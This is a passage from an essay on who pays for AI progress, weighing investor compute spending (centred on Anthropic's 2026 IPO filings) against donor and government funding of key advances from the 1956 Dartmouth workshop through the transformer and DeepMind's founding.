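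Developers of notable models have raised their training compute by about 4.1 times a year. Computing power per dollar has grown much more slowly, by about 1.3 times a year according to Barnett (2025) in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. To sustain this growth in compute, spending on a leading model has to rise slightly more than threefold every year. At that rate, the successor to a $1 million training run costs about $310 million five years later, and a donor who gives the same amount each year soon pays for almost none of it.

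Investors hoping for profit have so far paid for most of this compute. Governments could also raise such sums if they chose to, as the United States did for the Moon landings.

### Anthropic's revenue and its compute bill

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is the best-documented example. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and in November 2026 it became the first standalone frontier AI company to sell shares to the public, which required it to first file its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Over those years, it spent far more on compute than it earned in revenue.

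| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.1 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.69 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion | $0.57 billion |

The table's figures all come from Anthropic's own filings. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports the figures for the two half-years. The third-quarter figures are in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), except for the compute bill, which is in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of that is an accounting charge. Investors held notes they could exchange for shares, and the notes became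 a larger liability as the company's value rose.

The nine-month compute bill of about $19 billion is roughly twice what the Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest charities, gives to all causes in a year.

Less than half of this compute went on answering customers' queries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving customers took $2.4 billion of the bill for the first half of 2026. It estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the full split. If donors give a few hundred million dollars a year to AI research, Anthropic alone spends about as much on research compute every two weeks.

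By then, Anthropic's revenue from customers could pay for that research. After partner fees and the costs of marketing and serving customers, the company had about 66% of its revenue left, or nearly $11 billion. In early 2025 it earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was earning $2.08.

Investors paid for the earlier rounds. They covered Anthropic's operating losses of about $11 billion over 2024 and 2025, and Amazon alone has put in at least $13 billion. Anthropic will probably need their money for the next round too. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026), the company has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. About $71 billion is due within a year of September 2026. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion,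 less than those payments alone, though faster growth could close the gap.

Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and a private sale to large technology firms raised another $26 billion. Co-founders who sold some of their own shares received nearly $2 billion of the total. Anthropic listed compute among its planned uses for the rest.

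OpenAI earned less relative to its costs in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. Those figures became public through press reports rather than a filing, so they are less reliable than Anthropic's.

Some of the money invested in Anthropic returns to the investors as payment for their products. Amazon and Google own large stakes in the company and also sell it computing power, and several chip makers joined the private share sale. Such investors can profit from Anthropic's orders even if its shares do badly, so their investment is weaker evidence of confidence in the company than it appears. But the money still buys real chips, and Anthropic earns real revenue from customers, although five of them supplied about a quarter of it. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026)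 reports that many investors now doubt whether the returns will justify so much spending. If they stopped investing, the cycle of investment and spending would slow sharply.

The accounts give less support to the claim that one more dollar of investment matters. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, yet told investors that demand exceeded its compute. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter it also bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, which was a main reason for its operating loss. Extra money can therefore buy some compute quickly, but Anthropic was evidently limited more by the supply of chips and data centres than by a lack of investment.

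### Chips for gamers

Commercial money helped AI long before AI companies had customers. Graphics chips, which do most of the computation in training modern AI, were a product for computer gamers. Drawing a moving scene requires the same simple arithmetic for millions of points at once, and training a neural network is mostly simple arithmetic that a chip can also do in parallel. Nvidia launched its GeForce 256 for gamers in 1999. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that led much of the field to adopt neural networks.

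People who bought graphics cards in 1999 weren't trying to bring about transformative AI, but their purchases paid for years of chip development that an AI donor could hardly have afforded. In this case, university scientists benefited from a commercial product. Commercial investors don't deserve all the credit, because the US Defense Department had funded much of the early research on computer graphics, notably at the University of Utah.

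Kealey, the critic of public science funding, also thinks that technology usually leads science, with engineers improving existing technology by tinkering and scientists later working out why it works. The standard example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built a practical one in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the theory that became the foundation of thermodynamics in 1824. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, likewise argued that new instruments opened up new science more often than new theories produced technology. For example, spectacle makers invented the telescope before Galileo pointed one at Jupiter.

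AI offers some support for Kealey's claim. Engineers had to train many language models before anyone could discover the scaling laws, and there is still no good theory of why the laws hold. But the neural network came from scientists trying to understand the brain, decades before anyone could sell one. Counterexamples from other fields include nuclear power. The citation links that Ahmadpoor and Jones traced from patents back to research papers also count somewhat against a strong version of the claim.

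Even if Kealey and Price are right, that is only a reason to fund engineering rather than pure research. Donors could fund engineering too, though none could have matched the games market's spending.

### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that most innovation consists of "lots of little things", with a few bigger ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he gave the example of locomotives. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotive have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the largest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. He also pointed out that the few most-cited papers account for a relatively small share of all citations, and that the pattern is much the same in every field.

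Hanson added that a big idea usually needs many small matching ideas before it works. He was discussing how soon AI would arrive, not who should pay for it, but his point supports the case for commercial investment. A donor might fund the big idea, but a company with thousands of employees, and with customers who report problems, is better placed to find the hundreds of small ones.

Citations are a poor measure of how much a discovery contributes, since researchers stop citing ideas that everyone takes for granted. Hanson used the same picture of gradual progress to argue that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks much less plausible after the progress since 2019. His forecast relied on other assumptions too, so he could still be right about small improvements.

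### How much progress came from scale?

*Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reach the same performance with less training compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate this progress from the growth of compute from 2012 to 2023. They collected scores for 231 language models on standard tests of predicting text, and extended DeepMind's scaling law with terms for yearly improvement. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

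Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress at that rate had about the same effect as 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold. Together they raised "effective compute" 22-billion-fold, with physical compute contributing slightly under two-thirds of the rise on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in scores directly, using Shapley values. This method from game theory adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithms' share fell over time. It was about 41% of the improvement between a typical network of 2012 and a better one of 2016, but only about 7% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. (The transformer, which came from Google, is the design behind nearly all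 current language models.)

These percentages favor investors, but they are shares of a total, and compute and better algorithms may both have been necessary. A rough way to compare the two is to remove one and estimate how long the other would take to make up the loss. Compute doubled about every six months, so without better algorithms, developers would have needed about seven more years of growth in compute to reach the same point. Without the growth in compute, they would have needed about 13 more years of improvement in algorithms. By this estimate compute mattered more, but losing either would have caused a long delay.

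That calculation assumes that a better algorithm is equally useful at any scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that it isn't. They first took a small transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older kind of network called an LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. Adding estimates from other studies for better data and a few other changes brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

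Gundlach and colleagues then trained both LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. Adopting DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should enlarge datasets as fast as models gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and this change also matters more at large scale. Together, the two changes made up 88% of the total gain the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

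The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable values, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the measured trend would greatly change the figure of 352. The total gain of 3,360 times is also well below Ho and colleagues' 22,000, perhaps because the experiments didn't cover improvements in training data.

If the finding is roughly right, investors' spending on chips made researchers' ideas more valuable. A laboratory with a small budget would have gained far less from the same published methods than Google did. It might also fail to recognise a good method, because the method's advantages may appear only in a large test.

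The finding is awkward for Hanson, however. The switch from LSTMs to transformers alone made up 72% of the measured gain, which is a very large jump. Many small improvements may be hiding in the data and in later stages of training, which the experiments left out. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may similarly depend on fundamentally new designs, and looking for those is closer to what donors to pure research hope to pay for. (Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, incidentally, funded their study.)

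*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but raises another possible explanation for it. The paper contrasts two simple models of capability *C*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. In the usual model, *C* = *A* × *T*, so doubling either one doubles capability. In an extreme alternative, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms are useless without enough compute. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability in the second model is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves it at 100, while raising *T* to 100 increases it to 10,000.

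The other explanation is that researchers found methods suited to large scale because the field was moving toward large scale. If investors had never paid for so many chips, researchers might have looked for methods that work well on a few, and found some. The dependence on scale would then be partly a result of commercial investment, and would not prove that AI could only have advanced this way. This is hard to test, because nobody knows whether such methods exist.

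### What a small budget can still discover

Barnett's study is more encouraging for donors. To find out whether governments could slow AI by limiting access to compute, he listed 36 innovations that went into training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then estimated how much compute the original researchers had used in their published experiments on each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

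Eight H100s are well within a charity's means. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, they would cost about $210,000 a year.

The transformer took even less. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the power of one H100. DeepMind's 2022 scaling work, by contrast, required training more than 400 models. A modest laboratory could therefore have afforded the experiments behind the transformer, the more important of the two changes that mattered most in Gundlach and colleagues' study. But getting 352 times the value out of it still took vast commercial spending.

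Barnett's figures probably understate what innovation costs. They leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to check that a method still works at scale. They also leave out secret methods inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Barnett counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the progress.

Developing innovations is also becoming more expensive. The compute needed for a new one grew about 2.5 times a year, excluding those that needed almost no calculation. Barnett projects that the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which would cost $26 million a year at the same assumed rent. That would be affordable for a rich donor but too expensive for a nonprofit as small as EleutherAI.

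### Counting models and counting ideas

Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on data from the research group Epoch AI. This share is the most common measure of industry's lead. It was nearly 90% in 2024 and about 60% in 2023, according to the previous edition.

Deciding which models are notable takes some judgement. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the compilers of an earlier dataset of this kind, who resorted to "a subjective selection" for models from 2020 onward.

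A more serious problem is that counting models gives all the credit to whoever ran the final training and none to the earlier research that made it possible. Final training is the most expensive step, so this method will nearly always favor companies.

Counting ideas gives a different picture. Barnett names six innovations as examples, and university researchers led the work on four of them:

- byte-pair encoding, which splits words into pieces that a model can handle (Edinburgh)
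- RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range (Edinburgh)
- AdamW, a procedure for adjusting a model during training (Freiburg)
- FlashAttention, which makes transformers run faster on a given chip (Stanford)

Companies led the other two. Google developed the transformer, and Microsoft developed ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips. Six examples are far too few to establish companies' share of such advances, and the transformer probably mattered more than the other five combined. The 2025 AI Index found that universities still produced more of the most-cited AI research than companies did.

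Governments fund much of university research, so a count of ideas by funder might leave philanthropy with a small share too.

### Spending on applications

Much commercial spending on AI pays for answering queries, selling subscriptions and adapting existing models to particular jobs. A dollar spent helping an insurer process claims may do little to bring transformative AI closer. Anthropic's accounts partly support this objection. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its spending on sales and marketing rose 16-fold, while its spending on research and development rose about fivefold.

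Still, about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute went on training, research and internal use, so the objection is weak in its case. It is stronger against the capital spending of the largest technology firms, which also run advertising and ordinary cloud businesses on their new equipment.

Applications can also help indirectly, because their revenue pays for research and some of them are research tools. Programming is one of Claude's main commercial uses, and Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", by which he means using AI to build better AI. If that works, better programming ability would both bring in customers and speed up research.

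Competitors also get some of the benefit. Other developers train their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. They pay Anthropic for the answers, but they may get a capable model for much less than Anthropic spent. Nelson and Arrow thought this kind of spillover would discourage private research. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, but investors have kept funding the next model despite it.

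### If success made money worthless

The economist James Miller argued in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) that building AGI might earn a company trillions of dollars but might also change the world so much that money lost its value. His examples include both disasters and utopias. In one, humanity is extinct, and in another, the new powers redistribute wealth without regard to who owned what before. Shareholders gain nothing from a profit they can't spend, so they have no financial reason to pay for that kind of success.

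Investors won't necessarily avoid every project that might make money worthless. Suppose a cautious plan has a 20% chance of earning $1 trillion and otherwise earns nothing. It is worth $200 billion, before discounting for the wait. A reckless plan has the same 20% chance of earning $1 trillion, a 20% chance of making money worthless and a 60% chance of failure. Investors need to consider only the 80% of cases in which money still matters, and the plan succeeds in a quarter of those. It is therefore worth $250 billion, and investors would prefer it.

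If every success made money worthless, the shares would be worth nothing and nobody would invest. Miller's argument therefore counts against commercial investment only when the alternative to AGI is a profitable outcome. When the alternative is failure, investors who ignore the outcomes where money becomes worthless have a reason to take more risk. Miller was mainly worried about this gap between what pays shareholders and what is good for everyone, and he warned that a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with methods for keeping AGI friendly.

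In a reply published with Miller's chapter, Hanson accepted the logic but thought the assumptions extreme, since Miller imagined one company building the whole system and remaking the world overnight. Hanson also said that public companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, mostly make investments that poorly informed shareholders can feel confident about. Private companies made 54.5% of American business investment in 2007 and seemed 3.5 times more responsive to new opportunities, so he expected them to be more likely to take on an ambitious AI project. Most private companies (83.2%) are also managed by a controlling shareholder, who would probably think about what happens if money loses its value, even though the share price does not reflect this possibility.

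Anthropic now has features of both. Its shares trade publicly, but a company owned by its seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The law also requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against the public benefit. The founders could in principle pursue a project that might make the shares worthless, or refuse one that ordinary shareholders wanted.

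The filing also contains a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares. The prospect that Miller described evidently doesn't stop people from investing in companies trying to build very powerful AI. It may still influence which projects those companies choose, since we can't tell from a share sale which projects they turned down.

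## Who paid for the main advances from 1956 to 2017

Supporters of donations and supporters of investment both appeal to the history of AI. Much of the funding is on record because researchers usually name their funders at the end of a paper. The table follows the path to present language models, from the workshop that gave the field its name to Google's transformer. Most of the funding information comes from the acknowledgements and affiliations in the original papers, and the workshop figures come from the Rockefeller Foundation's archive.

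| Advance | Year | Place | Donors | Government | Commerce | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop | 1956 | Dartmouth College | Rockefeller Foundation, $7,500 | RAND, largely on Air Force money, helped its staff attend | IBM and Bell Laboratories did the same | Five weeks of meetings |
| Perceptron, an early neural network | 1958 | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | None named | Office of Naval Research | None named | Theory and computer trials |
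| Backpropagation, a way to train networks of many layers | 1986 | San Diego and Carnegie Mellon | System Development Foundation | Office of Naval Research | None named | Researchers' time |
| Convolutional network trained to read postcodes | 1989 | Bell Laboratories | None named | Postal Service supplied the images | AT&T | Staff and computers |
| LSTM, a network with a longer memory | 1997 | Munich and Lugano | Dalle Molle Foundation had set up the Lugano institute | German Research Foundation | None named | A research project |
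| Deep belief network | 2006 | Toronto and Singapore | Gatsby Charitable Foundation; part of CIFAR's money | Canadian research agencies; part of CIFAR's money | None named | Researchers' time and equipment |
| ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures | 2009 | Princeton | University fellowships | National Science Foundation | Research grants from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo | 3.2 million labelled images |
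| Neural attention | 2014 | Montreal and Bremen | Part of CIFAR's money | Canadian research council, research chairs and computing centres | A German software firm supported one author | Researchers' time and computing |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | None named | None named | Google | Staff, and eight chips for a few days |

AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, is missing because Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton named no funder in their paper. In 2014, they and two colleagues published a full account of dropout, a training method AlexNet had used, and thanked Canadian and Ontario public funders. Government money therefore probably paid for much of AlexNet too.

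Acknowledgements also tend to leave out professors' salaries. At Toronto, Montreal and San Diego, the money for these came partly from government, and at Princeton it came partly from an endowment funded by donors.

### A modest gamble

The Rockefeller Foundation had supported computing for two decades before the 1956 Dartmouth conference. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, it paid for a 100-ton mechanical computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and for some of Norbert Wiener's work on feedback, which led to his book *Cybernetics*. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy asked the foundation for $13,500 to run the conference for two months. He called its subject "artificial intelligence", the first known use of the term. Robert Morison, a director at the foundation, told McCarthy that the subject was hard to grasp and suggested "a modest gamble" of $7,500 for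 five weeks.

AI would probably have existed without this grant. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who attended the workshop, had already written, with RAND's support, a program that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon were also working on related problems. Without the grant they would have met later or in smaller groups, and the field might have a different name. Bringing them together was a good result for $7,500, but the Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, is too generous when it credits the grant with having "initiated a vast and valuable new area of knowledge".

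The foundation's support for computer science peaked with the Dartmouth workshop, and military and corporate money soon made its grants less necessary. According to the National Academies report on computing research, AI then grew largely on public money, mostly from the Defense Department, especially its research agency, DARPA.

### How donors helped neural networks

Donors' strongest claim to credit comes from the years when few people believed in neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of the perceptron, which could adjust only one layer of connections. By then most AI researchers were instead writing explicit rules for manipulating symbols. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, at the University of California, San Diego, wanted a model closer to the brain, and the National Science Foundation gave each of them a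 grant in the late 1970s.

Their colleague Don Norman obtained money from the Sloan Foundation to bring in young scientists from other fields. One was Hinton, who had left academia after finishing his thesis. The Golden Goose Award, which honours publicly funded research with unexpected benefits, has published his account. In it, San Diego first rejected him, then rang to offer him a place two hours after he had accepted another research post. He later called going there one of his best decisions.

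Without Sloan's money, Hinton would probably have stayed in research, but he might not have worked with Rumelhart. In 1986, the two of them and the mathematician Ronald Williams published the best-known paper on backpropagation. The method works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection slightly. It can therefore train several layers, which the perceptron's method could not.

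The authors thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation for funding. The foundation, now little known, made grants mainly from 1980 to 1988, after which it had given everything away, according to Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015) reproduces Hinton's story of how the foundation found him. A stranger called Smith said he was looking for speculative research to fund, especially projects that would either fail or take a very long time to succeed. Hinton received $350,000.

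The theory of underfunded research would predict almost exactly this, since no venture fund could offer such terms. The foundation grew out of a RAND spin-off that had made its profits largely by writing software for American air defence, so taxpayers had supplied much of its money. The grant to Hinton was still a donation by the usual test, because the foundation took no shares in return.

Commercial investors were also enthusiastic about AI in the 1980s, but mostly about methods other than neural networks. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a boom driven by "a flood of public money" and by expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Start-ups multiplied, then sales fell and investors left. A few investors backed neural networks. Technology Venture Investors funded a new firm, Synaptics, but a partner at the venture firm admits in The Scientist's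 *Neural Net Scientists Take Long View* that "we might be too early". He was right, and Synaptics became known for laptop touchpads rather than neural networks.

Large companies were more patient, which fits Rosenberg's argument that big, secure firms can afford some basic research. At AT&T's Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. Such a network checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns. AlexNet was a much larger convolutional network.

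Jerry Kaplan, a former Stanford researcher, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that AI "motors along" in its quiet periods on ordinary academic funding and good work inside some companies. The article concludes that philanthropy and government were the steady funders in those years. That is fair, but the government paid for much more of the research than philanthropy did.

### From Lugano to Google

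The LSTM is an example of how a donor can get too much credit. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of its two inventors, worked at an institute in Lugano, Switzerland, that the Dalle Molle Foundation had set up in 1988. The foundation's founder, Angelo Dalle Molle, was an Italian businessman who had made his money from the liqueur Cynar. However, Sepp Hochreiter, the other inventor, worked at a public university in Munich, and the only grant the two men acknowledged came from the publicly funded German Research Foundation. Dalle Molle deserves some credit for giving Schmidhuber a place to work, though a university might well have hired him instead.

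The supermarket heir David Sainsbury's charity, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, paid for a new computational neuroscience unit at University College London. Hinton became its first director in 1998 and later returned to Toronto. In 2004 he began leading a programme on neural computation for CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The programme regularly brought him together with LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and others who still believed in neural networks. CIFAR takes money from both Canadian governments and private donors.

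Two years later Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published the deep belief network, which they trained one layer at a time. It persuaded more researchers that networks with many layers could work. Hinton and his co-authors thanked the Gatsby foundation and three Canadian public funders. The method soon fell out of use, and CIFAR may have mattered more for keeping a small group together than for any particular result.

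ImageNet's funding is harder to classify. Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton collected millions of pictures from the internet and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the labels. Her own funding came from Microsoft and Google research grants. If the companies got no rights in return, those grants were donations, even though both companies stood to gain from better image recognition. The table lists them under commerce because the paper doesn't give their terms, and moving them would make this row look much more philanthropic.

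Neural attention came from Bengio's group in Montreal. Earlier neural translation programs converted a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they translated long sentences poorly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio designed a network that weighted each word of the original by its relevance to the next word of the translation. Nearly all the funders they named were Canadian public bodies.

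In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues at Google built the transformer mainly out of attention, dropping the recurrent networks used in earlier models. Google paid the team, but others had funded most of the earlier research it built on. Google had also hired many of the people who did that research, including, in 2013, Hinton and the two students who created AlexNet with him.

### DeepMind's beginnings

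DeepMind's founding is the clearest case in which donations and investment both contributed. Its founders were Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis and Legg met in about 2009 at the Gatsby unit, where Hassabis had a fellowship from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. Legg had written his doctorate on machine intelligence at the Dalle Molle institute in Lugano.

They needed an investor willing to back AGI, and there were very few. One was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a large donor to the Singularity Institute, the charity that Legg had criticised in his blog post. The institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, funded by donations and ticket sales. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. *Doomsdai*, a newspaper profile in DT Next, and Alton's *The end is nigh* both report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known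 researcher, helped introduce them to Thiel.

Hassabis had prepared for a year, according to Business Insider, citing a New York Times report. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but very different strengths. Thiel agreed to see him again the next day with Legg and Suleyman, and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment.

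Other investors followed. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists Elon Musk, the technology investor Scott Banister and the venture firm Horizons Ventures among DeepMind's owners. Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. By late 2013 DeepMind had a program that learned to play several Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

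Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The reported price is "more than $400 million" in LittleSis, $500 million in Karnofsky and $600 million in Fortune (2023). According to Fortune, OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit partly because they feared the purchase would lead to a Google monopoly.

Google then gave DeepMind far more than the early investors had. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion at the board game Go in October 2015 ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of about £477 million for 2019, a rate that would have used up Thiel's original investment in less than a day and a half. Google's parent also wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind that year.

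Google covered ten years of losses at DeepMind, which hardly any charity could have done, and this funded some very good science. DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis had been talking about "AI Scientists" since 2014, when the laboratory was still mostly teaching machines to play games. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind has used it on nearly all of the 200 million that researchers have identified. Fortune's *Nobel win for Google DeepMind cofounder shows progress towards vision* (2024) reports that more than two million people have used AlphaFold.

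Gatsby's money gave Hassabis and Legg a place to meet, and the donor-funded Summit led to their introduction to Thiel. But Hassabis had been planning his approach for a year, so he would probably have found another way to reach Thiel or a similar investor. Ben Goertzel, who had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, was looking for money for OpenCog in the same year. He knew the same circle at least as well but raised far less than $2.25 million. An introduction was evidently not enough unless the investor wanted to back the founders.

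On the other hand, investors interested in AGI were so rare in 2010 that a missed meeting might have caused a delay of a year or more. The donations involved were also tiny, so if the Summit brought the sale to Google forward by even a few months, it was probably one of the most effective uses of money for speeding up AI in this history, although its organisers were trying to make AI safe and did not want to speed it up.

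### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went much further in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. His reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". DT Next quotes the last reason and reports that Altman also thought Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky has spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could kill everyone, as TIME reported in its profile of him, so he probably did not welcome the credit for accelerating AGI.

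If Altman is right, donors did a great deal to bring AGI closer by paying Yudkowsky's salary. But that would be strange support for the case for pure research, because Yudkowsky's influence came from writing about the dangers of AI, and he built none of the systems in question.

Altman is a good source on why he and his friends started OpenAI, but a less reliable one on DeepMind, which he had no part in founding. To know whether Yudkowsky accelerated AI, he would also have to know what would have happened if Yudkowsky had never written anything, and he can't. He may also have made the remark partly to tease a critic. It is good evidence that Yudkowsky had influence, but we can't rely on it to estimate how many years that influence saved.

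The LessWrong post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* cited the remark in arguing that warnings about AI and progress in AI reinforce each other. One commenter accepted that Yudkowsky had helped bring about OpenAI but doubted that OpenAI had made much difference. Another thought OpenAI had sped up the whole field. A third objected to the blame rather than the facts, comparing it to blaming Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima.

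The disagreement between the first two matters most, because if Google would have built similar language models at about the same time anyway, even a decisive influence on OpenAI's founding saved very little time.

### Whose money was it mostly?

Government was the main named source of research money for four of the nine advances in the table: the perceptron, the LSTM, the deep belief network and neural attention. Companies paid for two, the postcode reader and the transformer, and a donor was the main funder of one, the Dartmouth workshop. Backpropagation and ImageNet had mixed funding, and we can't assign them to one main source because the papers don't give the amounts.

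Donors nevertheless appear in six of the nine rows, which makes their supporters' case attractive. A foundation that pays for a fellowship or a workshop gets credit for a breakthrough even if it supplied a small part of the money. Government's share might also be larger than four rows. If the System Development Foundation's fortune counts as defence money, backpropagation becomes a fifth, and AlexNet would probably have been a sixth.

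The count also depends on which advances the table includes. Adding more from after 2012 would add more from Google, and including faster chips would give companies far more credit. So the count is good evidence against the claim that philanthropy paid for the science, but it can't give precise shares.

### The grants nobody remembers

Listing only successes makes funders look better than their full records do. The System Development Foundation's $350,000 for Hinton looks inspired, but the same foundation gave many millions of dollars to set up the Center for the Study of Language and Information at Stanford, whose founders hoped to explain meaning through logic and philosophy. The centre did respected work, but it contributed little to present language models. In 1985, Hinton's grant would have looked like a minor part of the foundation's giving.

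Judging whether donors chose well would require a list of all their grants and the share that produced useful results. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list for AI. It would have to include projects similar to CogPrime that donors funded, and workshops that produced nothing.

The records of governments and investors also need correcting for hindsight. DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993, and fell well short of the machine intelligence it had hoped for. Venture funds lost money on expert systems. Hindsight may still inflate the record of donors more, because they made fewer and smaller grants in AI, so a single famous success has a larger effect on how their record looks.

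### Would someone else have done it?

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most discoveries would have happened without the people who made them. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases in which two or more scientists made the same discovery independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton thought that even when only one scientist was known to have made a discovery, others were usually about to make it too. Scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them often drop the work and leave no record of how close they were.

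More than one group arrived at several of the advances in the table, or at something close to them. Seppo Linnainmaa in Helsinki published the mathematics behind backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos at Harvard proposed something close to the neural-network version in 1974. David Parker and LeCun each worked it out again around 1985. Seven weeks after the Montreal paper on attention, DeepMind researchers released a network that used a similar method to read from a memory. In May 2017, a month before the transformer, Facebook published a translation program that had also dropped the older recurrent design, though it kept convolutions.

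The LSTM fits less well. Other researchers knew that ordinary networks lost information too quickly, but a simpler network that did much the same job, the gated recurrent unit, did not appear until 2014. ImageNet may also have been unusual. The idea was easy to have, but many colleagues thought that years of labelling pictures was a poor use of a young professor's time.

Merton's 264 cases can't show how common such duplication is, because he went looking for duplicates and would not have counted discoveries that only one person could have made. Discoveries described as simultaneous can also be many years apart. According to the psychologist Dean Simonton, who reanalysed Merton's cases, only about a fifth of them fell within a single year, and about a third took ten years or more to be duplicated. If AI is similar, a funder who paid for the first version sometimes brought the advance forward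 by a decade.

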